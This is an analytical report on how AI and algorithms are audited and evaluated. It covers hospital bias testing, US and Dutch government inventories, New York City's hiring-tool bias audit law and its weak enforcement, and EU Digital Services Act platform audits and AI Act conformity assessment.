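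Examiners are still asking more about AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a June Reuters report that such questions had become part of routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, got their own list of questions, documents and risk tiers in September. A bank in late 2026 can therefore expect more questions about its AI than before, but fewer formal consequences if its answers are poor.

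### What hospitals test

Hospitals use predictive models for tasks such as estimating which inpatients are developing sepsis. A model that worked in the hospitals where its developer tested it may do worse on different patients, so a careful hospital repeats the test on its own records. It might also check for bias by comparing false alarm rates between groups of patients. If the model wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 white patients without sepsis and 30 of 200 Black patients without it, the rate is 10 percent for white patients and 15 percent for Black patients.

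The best-known figures come from a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper that used the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, about 65 percent of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61 percent had evaluated models for accuracy and 44 percent for bias. MedTech Dive quoted the researchers' concern about the 56 percent that had not evaluated models for bias.

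Many of that 56 percent had probably tested at least one model for bias. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of the same survey for the federal health department, reports that in 2023, 44 percent of hospitals had tested all or most of their models for bias and 29 percent had tested only some or a few. The *Health Affairs* figure matches the 44 percent, so it seems that the 56 percent includes the second group and that 73 percent of these hospitals had checked at least one model for bias.

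The 2024 survey shows some progress in testing. Of the 2,080 hospitals that answered the question about predictive AI, 71 percent used it. Among 1,587 users, 82 percent had tested at least some models for accuracy and 74 percent for bias, hardly more than a year earlier. The share that had tested all or most of their models rose more, from 63 to 71 percent for accuracy and from 44 to 57 percent for bias. Multiplying 71 percent by 57 percent suggests that roughly 40 percent of all US hospitals used predictive AI and had tested all or most of their models for bias.

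The averages hide large differences between hospitals. The table gives the share of users that had tested all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 85% | 83% |
| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 35% | 43% |
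| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 59% | 41% | 47% |

Money and staff explain part of this, but small hospitals also have a statistical problem. A hospital with 20 beds might treat 20 sepsis patients in a year. If the model catches 14 of them, its detection rate is 70 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 88 percent, so even after checking, the hospital doesn't know whether the model is any good. A chain can get a more precise estimate by pooling records from all its sites. The very high for-profit figures are somewhat suspect, because a chain's head office may answer for dozens of hospitals at once, so that one policy is counted dozens of times.

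The survey measures evaluation more than audit. It asks what share of models "have been evaluated" on local data, but not when, against what threshold or what happened to models that did badly. Many respondents, typically chief information officers, didn't know the answer, including 21 percent when the question was about bias. If the percentages include those respondents, as the notes suggest, only about 5 percent of hospitals said that they had tested no model for bias. In 2024, 66 percent of hospitals using predictive AI said that a special committee was accountable for evaluation, and 60 percent named department leaders, who may also have chosen the model.

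About half of hospitals responded in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers for size, ownership and similar traits, but hospitals proud of their AI governance may have been more likely to respond, and weighting can't correct for that. The evaluation questions also covered only predictive models, although 31.5 percent of hospitals in the same survey already used generative AI in their records systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. The American Hospital Association (2026) has included AI questions again in this year's survey, so better figures should follow.

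### What governments disclose

The US government publishes an inventory of its AI uses, which almost no company does. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution whether such growth reflected better reporting or new uses, and she said it was probably both, also naming NASA as a factor. The inventory omits some of the most important uses because the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit one.

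A White House memo of April 2025 requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses of AI, roughly those that can seriously affect people's rights or safety. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside tally of the published entries, finds 445 such uses. Agencies reported having pre-deployment testing in place for 45 of them (10 percent) and independent review for 37 (8 percent). Testing was in progress for another 82, and review for another 90. For 318 uses (71 percent), agencies gave no answer about either testing or review.

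Those blanks make the figures hard to use. If every agency that left the field blank had arranged an independent review, the share would be 80 percent instead of 8. That seems unlikely, since an agency that had completed a review could easily have said so. Some blanks may belong to systems that aren't running yet, as FedScoop notes that most federal uses are still at the pilot stage or earlier. Agencies have also found the work difficult. BABL AI, which sells independent evaluations, reports in *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* that the White House budget office gave 206 uses an extra year to comply in 2024, and that agencies named independent evaluation among the obstacles.

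The Dutch have gone further, with an outside audit of the government's AI by the Netherlands Court of Audit, which is independent of the ministries it examines. When it first looked at algorithms, in 2021, it found that they could be analysed and were not black boxes. For one algorithm, however, it found that the responsible minister had no information about its quality and referred the auditors to the supplier.

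A year later, the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms against a set of basic requirements. Its *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that three met all the requirements. The other six failed at least one, exposing the government to risks such as bias, data leaks, unauthorised access and poor control over how an algorithm performed. Nine algorithms are too few to give a failure rate for a whole government. The responsible minister immediately promised to work through the shortcomings with the agencies.

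In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which had earlier audited individual algorithms, asked 70 public bodies what AI they used or had used, and they named 433 systems. Its report, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), found that only 5 percent of these, or about 22, appeared in the public Algorithm Register, so an auditor or journalist who started from the register would have missed the rest. For more than half of the 433, the bodies said they hadn't weighed the benefits against the risks.

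The bodies also rated their own systems, mostly as "minimal risk". In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), the court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, pointed out that they have an incentive to choose this rating because minimal-risk systems avoid many of the requirements. A system rated too low is almost as likely to escape audit as one that was never listed. US agencies have the same incentive to avoid the "high-impact" label, and FedScoop found that they differ widely in how many high-impact uses they disclose.

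### Does supervision make review more common?

Supervision seems to make practice more uniform. Validators at large US banks would expect to examine a model's design, monitor it and compare its predictions with outcomes, because supervisors described those steps in 2011. Hospitals that say they "evaluated" a model may have done quite different things, and no examiner checks their records.

It is harder to say whether supervision also makes review more common. Guidance describes what banks should do, not how many do it, so there is no bank figure to compare with the hospitals' 57 percent. The US federal inventory suggests that a written requirement achieves little by itself. Agencies have been ordered to test their high-impact AI, but for most of it they haven't publicly said whether they did. The Dutch audit of nine algorithms got a quicker response, perhaps because it named specific systems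 and their faults.

Banks also have a motive that the other two sectors mostly lack, because a bad credit model loses the bank's own money, while a biased sepsis alarm or a faulty benefits algorithm mostly harms other people. Resources matter too. Hospitals in chains are twice as likely as independent ones to test most of their models for bias, and it's hard to see how supervision could explain that.

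The 2026 changes may help to separate these explanations. Supervisors no longer advise large banks to review every model each year, and examiners can't criticise banks merely for ignoring the new guidance. If the banks keep to their old schedule, self-interest was probably a large part of why they reviewed their models. If reviews become rarer, particularly for models whose mistakes hurt customers more than the bank, supervisors influenced the banks more than their cautious wording suggested.

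## Bias audits of hiring tools under New York City law

New York City offers the best-measured test of whether a legal duty makes organisations audit their AI. Under Local Law 144, in force since 5 July 2023, employers must commission a yearly bias audit of certain hiring and promotion software and post a summary of the results online. Outsiders can count these postings, but they can't count a bank's internal validations. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

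### What the law requires

The city passed the law in late 2021. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2023), which enforces it, adopted the detailed rules after two rounds of public comment and two delays. The rules apply to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or classify people, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. A CV-screening tool is a typical example.

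The job also has to be in the city. The department's slides for auditors, *DCWP AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry*, explain that a fully remote job counts if the employer's only office is in New York and doesn't count if the employer has no office there. If the employer has offices in New York and elsewhere, whether the job counts depends on the facts.

The employer that uses the tool must have it audited. Most employers lease their tools, and a city has little power over a software company based elsewhere. As a result, the employer often can't see the model or its training data, and neither can the auditor it hires. The auditor must be independent, which Wright and colleagues describe as an expert with no financial stake in the company or the result.

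The employer must post the summary conspicuously on the employment section of its website. The summary must give the impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity and each combination of the two, the number of applicants whose group is unknown, and the date the employer first used the tool. The employer must also notify applicants that a tool will assess them. Wright and colleagues point out that the employer need not offer an alternative unless another law requires one, for example for a disabled applicant, which means many people can avoid the tool only by not applying. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) nevertheless describes a right to opt out.

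Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law doesn't specify whether a violation is one tool, one applicant or one job advert. A single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500.

### How an employer can decide that the law does not apply

Under the city's rules, the law covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, such as a recruiter's opinion.

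Suppose two retailers lease the same CV tool. The first gives the tool's score 40 percent of the weight in its decision, and a work sample and the recruiter's opinion 30 percent each, so it needs an audit. The second weights all three equally and doesn't need one, because the score doesn't outweigh the other two. An applicant would get the same score at both and couldn't tell which retailer the law covered. The second retailer's official weights may also not match what happens in practice, if its recruiter never reads the low-scoring CVs.

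Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had posted an audit under a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered. Other employers announced that they did not rely solely on such tools, which doesn't by itself exempt them.

An employer can also stop using the software. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some did so even though nobody was enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

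### How the impact ratio works

For a tool that passes or rejects applicants, the impact ratio compares selection rates. If the tool selects 60 of 200 men and 33 of 150 women, the rates are 30 and 22 percent, and the women's impact ratio is 22/30, or 0.73.

That is below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies use as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. The gap doesn't prove discrimination, because with this many applicants one at least this large would occur by chance about nine times in a hundred.

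Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. The auditor then finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scored above the median. Suppose 105 of 200 men and 70 of 150 women scored above it. The scoring rates are 52.5 percent for men and 46.7 percent for women. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.89, which is above the benchmark.

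But suppose the retailer interviews only the 35 highest scorers, and 26 of them are men. Then 13 percent of the men and 6 percent of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.46. The published ratio of 0.89 would still be correct, but an applicant would learn almost nothing from it about her chances of getting an interview. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the required metrics more generally for not representing how employers use these tools.

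Each ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so none should exceed 1. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54 percent of the audits they collected, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. If a tool selects three of the four applicants in a tiny group and 30 percent of a large one, using the tiny group as the comparison gives the large group a ratio of 0.4. An auditor who considers four people too few for a comparison would use the large group instead, which gives the large group a ratio of 1 and the tiny group 2.5.

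### What the law leaves out

Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so it allows the retailer to post its 0.73 and keep using the tool, although state and federal discrimination laws still apply. The city's "bias audit" is closer to an evaluation than to most audits, because the auditor checks that the calculation follows the city's rules but doesn't have to conclude whether the result is acceptable.

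The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks the right people. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1 in any large sample. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who sell software for these audits, note in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) that equal selection rates don't show that a model evaluates qualifications accurately. They add that the ratio doesn't cover later steps, such as interviews, where people can undo or worsen what the model did.

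The required categories are sex and race or ethnicity, so a tool that rejected everyone over 50 could show no disparities in its audit. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In the reports that Wright and colleagues read, this exclusion removed 20 percent of the impact ratios, mostly those of Indigenous groups. The rule makes sense for the retailer, where 2 percent of 350 applicants is seven people, but much less sense for a vendor with 100,000 applicants, where a group of 1,900 could go unreported. A minimum number of people would have been a better threshold than a minimum percentage.

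### How many employers have posted an audit

The first counts of companies with public audit results were low. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, asked lawyers and auditors for tips, searched the web, and found five.

In a more systematic search by Wright and colleagues, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to half an hour per employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a keen job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (5 percent) had posted an audit.

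Even 5 percent may be too high for ordinary employers. The researchers drew the 391 employers at random from a list of 511, mostly large internship providers and companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The list also included the employers from their pilot study, which had searched for posted audits and found 14. If all 14 were on the list, about 11 of them would be expected in the random sample, which is more than half of the 18 audits found. Without those 11, the rate for the whole sample would be about 2 percent.

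However, the students missed some audit reports. When the team emailed employers to check, two of the 26 that replied supplied reports the search hadn't found. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see any notices sent only to applicants.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours trying to find every audit and, by early November 2024, had collected 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, since one report may cover several tools or jobs. Eleven firms did the audits, and three of them, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers had posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, erasing the earlier result.

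The audits are supposed to be yearly, but the team found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool or published after the search ended.

### Why a missing audit is not a violation

An employer can lack a posted audit without violating the law, so a posting rate of 5 percent doesn't imply a violation rate of 95 percent. The employer might not use the kind of hiring tool the law covers, or it may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool isn't covered. It may never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit but be hiding it, or have posted it somewhere nobody checked. An outside observer can't tell which of these explanations applies, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

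Of the study's 267 employers with New York jobs, 14 posted audits. The compliance rate can't be calculated because the number of employers that used covered tools is unknown. It would be 70 percent if 20 did and 7 percent if 200 did. Of the 26 employers that replied to the study's emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them, but those that replied may not be typical, and nobody checked their answers.

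A comparison by Gerchick and colleagues has a similar problem. They found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies and cite an industry report that more than 98 percent use applicant tracking software. This software often ranks candidates, but some companies may use it only to store CVs and book interviews, so the gap between the two figures does not show how many companies break the law.

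Still, I doubt that so few large employers use covered tools. More likely, many have interpreted the three-part test to exclude their tools, since this lets them avoid an audit and nobody reviews their interpretation.

### Audits that clients kept to themselves

In a companion study to *Null Compliance*, Lara Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who do these audits. According to Wright and colleagues, several audit providers said that some employers had commissioned an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Interviewees also said that, in their experience, many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths benchmark. These interviews can establish that some employers withhold audits, but not how often.

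Employers avoid publishing audits because of the legal risk. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.73 gives a rejected applicant's lawyer a starting point for a federal discrimination claim, and no federal rule protects an employer for publishing it. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore advise clients that breaking the city law is safer, because federal and private cases can cost much more than the city's fines. But employers also had little reason to expect the city to fine them at all, and this matters more than the size of the penalties. The first US settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, one of the cases Wright and colleagues cite, cost the company $365,000, which is less than a year of maximum city fines for one violation.

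Part of this risk may be shrinking. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that handles job discrimination, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking the protection against employment practices that affect groups unequally. That might make employers less afraid of a federal investigation, but applicants can still sue.

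If employers withheld unfavorable audits, the published ones would make hiring tools look better than they are. Suppose 100 employers each commission an audit, and 40 of the audits show a ratio below 0.8. If all 60 employers with good results publish and only 10 of the other 40 do, 10 of the 70 published audits, or 14 percent, will show a ratio below 0.8, compared with 40 percent of all audits.

The published results only partly fit this pattern. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386, which seems suspiciously few. In the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, however, 53 percent of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers do publish some unfavorable results. The two studies used different samples, and the first figure counts ratios while the second counts audits. An audit can report up to 23 ratios (two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups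 and 14 combinations). If each had an independent 3 percent chance of falling below 0.8, about half of the audits reporting all 23 would contain at least one.

### The data behind the numbers

Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and the auditor has to leave them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues found missing demographic information in 83 percent of audits, and in several, applicants with missing information far outnumbered those with complete information.

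They calculated how much missing answers could change the reported ratio. Suppose a tool selects *s* of *n* known applicants from a group, and *x* more applicants gave no answer. If all *x* belonged to that group, its true selection rate could be anywhere from *s*/(*n* + *x*), if the tool rejected them all, to (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*), if it selected them all. The retailer's tool selected 33 of 150 women, and the sex of another 50 applicants was unknown. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 33/200 to 83/200, or 16.5 to 41.5 percent. The men's rate was 30 percent, so the ratio, reported as 0.73, could be anywhere from 0.55 to 1.38.

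Gerchick and colleagues did this for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants were distributed like the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent.

The rules also let an employer rely on results pooled from many users of the same tool, as long as it has contributed some data of its own. Suppose the vendor adds the retailer's applicants to those of other clients, whose version of the tool selected 900 of 3,000 men and 870 of 3,000 women. The pooled rates are 960/3,200 and 903/3,150, which gives a ratio of 0.96. The retailer can post that figure, although its own is 0.73. Readers usually can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the results. Gerchick and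 colleagues think it likely that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted results from the same underlying analyses of HireVue's tools, which the pooling rule may well allow.

If an employer has too little real data, the auditor may use "test data", which the rules define only as data that doesn't come from real use of the tool. About 16 percent of the reports used test data. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Such an audit can't measure bias in the tool, because random scores should produce an impact ratio close to 1 whether or not the tool is biased.

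Auditors mostly have to trust the data they receive. Groves and colleagues' interviewees said they had difficulty getting the data they needed. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino note that the law doesn't say where or when the data must come from. Based on the population figures in some published audits, they suspect that the applicants weren't New Yorkers. They suggest that regulators fully re-examine a small random share of audited tools, running each tool alongside its developers. This would cost far less than checking every audit and would make it risky to supply data chosen to give a favorable result.

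### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

DCWP had relied mainly on complaints. To test this system, the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post, reports two complaints in two years.

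A complaint system suits this law badly, even when the complaint line works, because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, let alone how much weight it had. Workers whose employer withholds wages, by contrast, can see it on a payslip.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted the results. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Some companies may have had several potential violations, so 17 isn't a count of companies that broke the law. The 32 companies came from lists of companies with published audits, made by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the review didn't cover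 employers that posted nothing.

Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor the yearly deadline, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violators without them, citing limited resources. It also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but that isn't very reassuring, because it had waited for complaints while most test calls were misrouted.

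Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees.

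It is unclear how much of this will extend to Local Law 144. Most of the initiatives WilmerHale describes concern prices, fees and subscriptions, and as of mid-2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the bias audit law. Levine's department could start by reversing the decision not to look for violators, which makes an employer that posts a flawed audit easier to catch than one that posts nothing.

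## Audits of online platforms and high-risk AI under European Union law

The EU publishes a list of the online services that need an audit, whereas New York leaves each employer to decide whether its bias audit law applies. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month, about a tenth of the population. Each service must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report, so anyone can use the list to see which reports are missing.

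DSA audits are separate from the conformity assessments that the EU's AI Act requires for AI systems it classes as high-risk, though people often confuse the two. DSA audits began in 2024, cover a few dozen services and examine how a whole company complies with rules about online content. The AI Act's assessments, which become mandatory in December 2027, will cover individual AI products, probably in far greater numbers, and most makers will assess their own.

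### What a platform audit covers

Platforms have long published figures about their own content moderation. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) notes that doubts about these figures led to calls for outside verification. DSA auditors check how a platform handles users' complaints and reports of illegal content, labels advertising, and protects children.

The platform rules apply to AI mainly through recommender systems, the software that chooses which video or post a user sees next. Platforms must explain in plain language the main factors their recommenders use, and the largest must offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The largest platforms must also assess each year whether their service, including its recommender, creates "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content or harm to fundamental rights, and must reduce those risks.

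A DSA audit examines an organisation that runs AI, but most of the work has little to do with AI. Of the roughly 70 obligations audited for a typical Google service, only about four deal specifically with recommender systems.

### One audit from contract to response

Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) describes the second yearly audit of its five designated services: Search, YouTube, Maps, Play and Shopping. Google chose and paid the accountancy firm Ernst & Young (EY), as it had the year before. The law requires auditors to be independent and technically competent. Auditors attach their contract and evidence of independence to the published report, as the accountancy firm BDO (2025) did when it audited X.

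EY's audit of Google covered the year from 1 June 2024 to 31 May 2025. EY generally judged an obligation unmet if Google's procedure for meeting it had worked for less than 95 percent of the year, or if more than 5 percent of cases were wrong. One obligation is to publish terms and conditions in the official languages of every country where the service operates. The Google Maps Platform terms were available in only three of the 24 languages until 27 April 2025 and in all 24 after that, so they complied for 34 of 365 days, or 9 percent. Another Maps document was unavailable in two of the languages all year. EY's finding on this obligation was negative.

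EY finished the audits on 27 August 2025 and wrote a separate report on each service. Across the five, it assessed 352 obligations and gave 305 positive opinions, 26 "positive with comments" and 21 negative. Under the Commission's rules, a negative opinion on any one obligation makes the overall opinion negative, so all five services received negative overall opinions.

Google objects that this rule hides its 94 percent compliance and penalises faults the company has already fixed. It has a point, because if each of 70 obligations had an independent 6 percent chance of a negative finding, only about 1 percent of services would avoid one altogether (0.94⁷⁰ = 0.013). In practice faults cluster at certain companies, so the share would be higher. But Google's 94 percent is also a poor summary, since it counts a missing translation as much as a failure to assess risks to children.

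The audit reports came out in late November with Google's response. In these responses, platforms must say how they will follow each recommendation or why they won't. Google had already fixed 18 of the 21 negative findings. On YouTube, 24 of 33 sets of terms weren't available in every language, and EY recommended publishing them in the missing languages by the end of February 2026. Google translated the set missing from the most languages (16) and promised to assess the other 23 and act "to the extent necessary and appropriate".

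### Results so far

EY, Deloitte and KPMG audited 17 of the 19 services in the first round of Digital Services Act audits in 2024, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Only AliExpress and X changed auditors in the second round, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which compares the two rounds. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in how the audits look, but readers can check its counts against the public reports.

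| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Services that owed an audit | 19 | 25 |
| Reports in KPMG's comparison | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Other overall opinion, or none | 3 | 4 |
| Obligations judged positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations judged positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations judged negative | 11% | 6% |

The shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX had published no report by December 2025. Four services in the 2025 column did not receive a negative overall opinion. Stripchat received a fully positive one, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

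The percentages seem to leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, since the other three categories already add up to 100. At Facebook, Instagram and Zalando, auditors reached no conclusion on 17 to 20 percent of obligations. For Facebook and Instagram this was mainly because the Commission was investigating them, and for Zalando because the auditor had too little evidence.

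The hardest obligation to meet in 2025 was promptly telling people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how they can challenge it. Auditors gave 43 percent of services a negative opinion on this. The share of negative opinions on the various recommender system duties fell from between 13 and 25 percent in 2024 to zero in 2025, though auditors still complained that platforms said too little about how much weight each factor carries. Results were weaker for the broad duty to reduce systemic risks, on which only 30 percent of services got a fully positive opinion.

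Some changes between the rounds are hard to interpret. Wikipedia kept the same auditor but went from being the only service without a negative finding in 2024 to having the highest share of them in 2025. Part of that increase may come from how KPMG counted findings. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every obligation in the article, so one fault could count several times.

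Some documents from the third round were still unpublished on 1 December, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), so it's too early to add a column for 2026. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

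### Where auditors hold back

The most serious complaint about these audits is that auditors often decline to judge the obligations that matter most. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok, because the Commission was investigating them. EY said it couldn't obtain enough evidence for an opinion because the investigation might turn up significant contrary evidence. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO, recommends giving no conclusion in many such cases.

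Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, replies that the law contains no such exception and that EY itself reported that Facebook cooperated fully. Albert suspects that auditors fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. That fear is understandable, but the auditors' stated reason would apply to every audit, because an auditor can only judge the evidence available at the time and somebody else may always know more.

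FTI Consulting audited X in the first round while the Commission was investigating the company, and still gave negative opinions on how X had assessed and reduced systemic risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld its conclusions on the obligations under investigation. BDO made no negative finding on any obligation in the second round, but it gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. For the same reason, Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

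Holznagel also found that auditors rarely interpret what the law requires. For Facebook, EY copied the text of each provision as its criterion and added Meta's own definition where there was one. Its contract excluded opinions on legal interpretation. Meta defines a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours, so EY could check whether Facebook met that target without judging whether 72 hours was timely. The Commission's rules partly encourage this, since they require auditors to base their criteria on information that includes the platform's benchmarks. Holznagel thinks the Commission can't have meant to let platforms define their own duties.

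DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audit reports on eight platforms' duty to let influencers declare paid content, and found that auditors documented compliance in significantly different ways.

As AI audits, the platform audits are weakest in their treatment of algorithms. EY inspected the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender and confirmed that its main factors matched those YouTube had published. But EY's report gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", explaining that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may carry their programmers' biases. Holznagel calls this "a white flag", and those risks do seem to be a reason to test the algorithm. The rules require such tests only when an auditor has "reasonable doubts". Holznagel argues that published research and whistleblowers' evidence on recommenders should have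 raised such doubts.

More testing might have caught a fault that campaigners had already noticed. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but the setting didn't stay on, and EY's audits didn't mention the problem. However, Meta (2024) reports that the first audit did find that Facebook Dating had given users no way to refuse recommendations based on their activity in Meta's apps, a fault Meta had fixed that February.

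### Who assesses high-risk AI

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is used for a listed purpose, such as hiring, or as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the maker must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as training data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For most of the listed purposes, the maker assesses compliance itself.

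The maker of a CV-screening tool, for example, would check its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, sign a declaration of conformity and put a CE mark on the product, with no outside assessment required. In cases that do require one, the maker hires a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has found competent to do these assessments and has reported to the Commission.

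| High-risk system | Example | Who assesses it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed use other than biometrics | CV-screening tool | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Listed biometric use | Facial recognition | The maker, if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise usually a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a regulated product | Software that reads medical scans | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

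A maker can also conclude that its system isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk, even though its use is listed. New York employers exempt themselves in much the same way, but in the EU the maker must document its reasoning, enter the system in a public database and show the assessment to the authorities on request. Outsiders should therefore at least be able to see that the maker has claimed an exemption.

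Notified bodies are not necessarily independent. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) notes that scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private bodies that have contracts with the makers they assess. DSA auditors have the same conflict of interest, though their reports are public.

### Late standards and new dates

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July. It delayed the duties for listed uses by 16 months and moved those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

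The main reason was that the harmonised standards weren't ready. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the European Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to one in its Official Journal, a maker who follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Without these standards, the CV vendor has to work out for itself what level of accuracy is "appropriate", and a rival could reasonably settle on a much lower one. The Commission also cited delays in appointing national authorities and assessment bodies when it proposed the amendment.

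The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still developing the standards in March 2026, according to the trade site Tech Jacks Solutions, and the July amendment described the standards as delayed. The amendment also directs the Commission to request further standards for AI in regulated products. The new deadlines are fixed, so another delay to the standards wouldn't postpone the duties unless legislators changed the law again.

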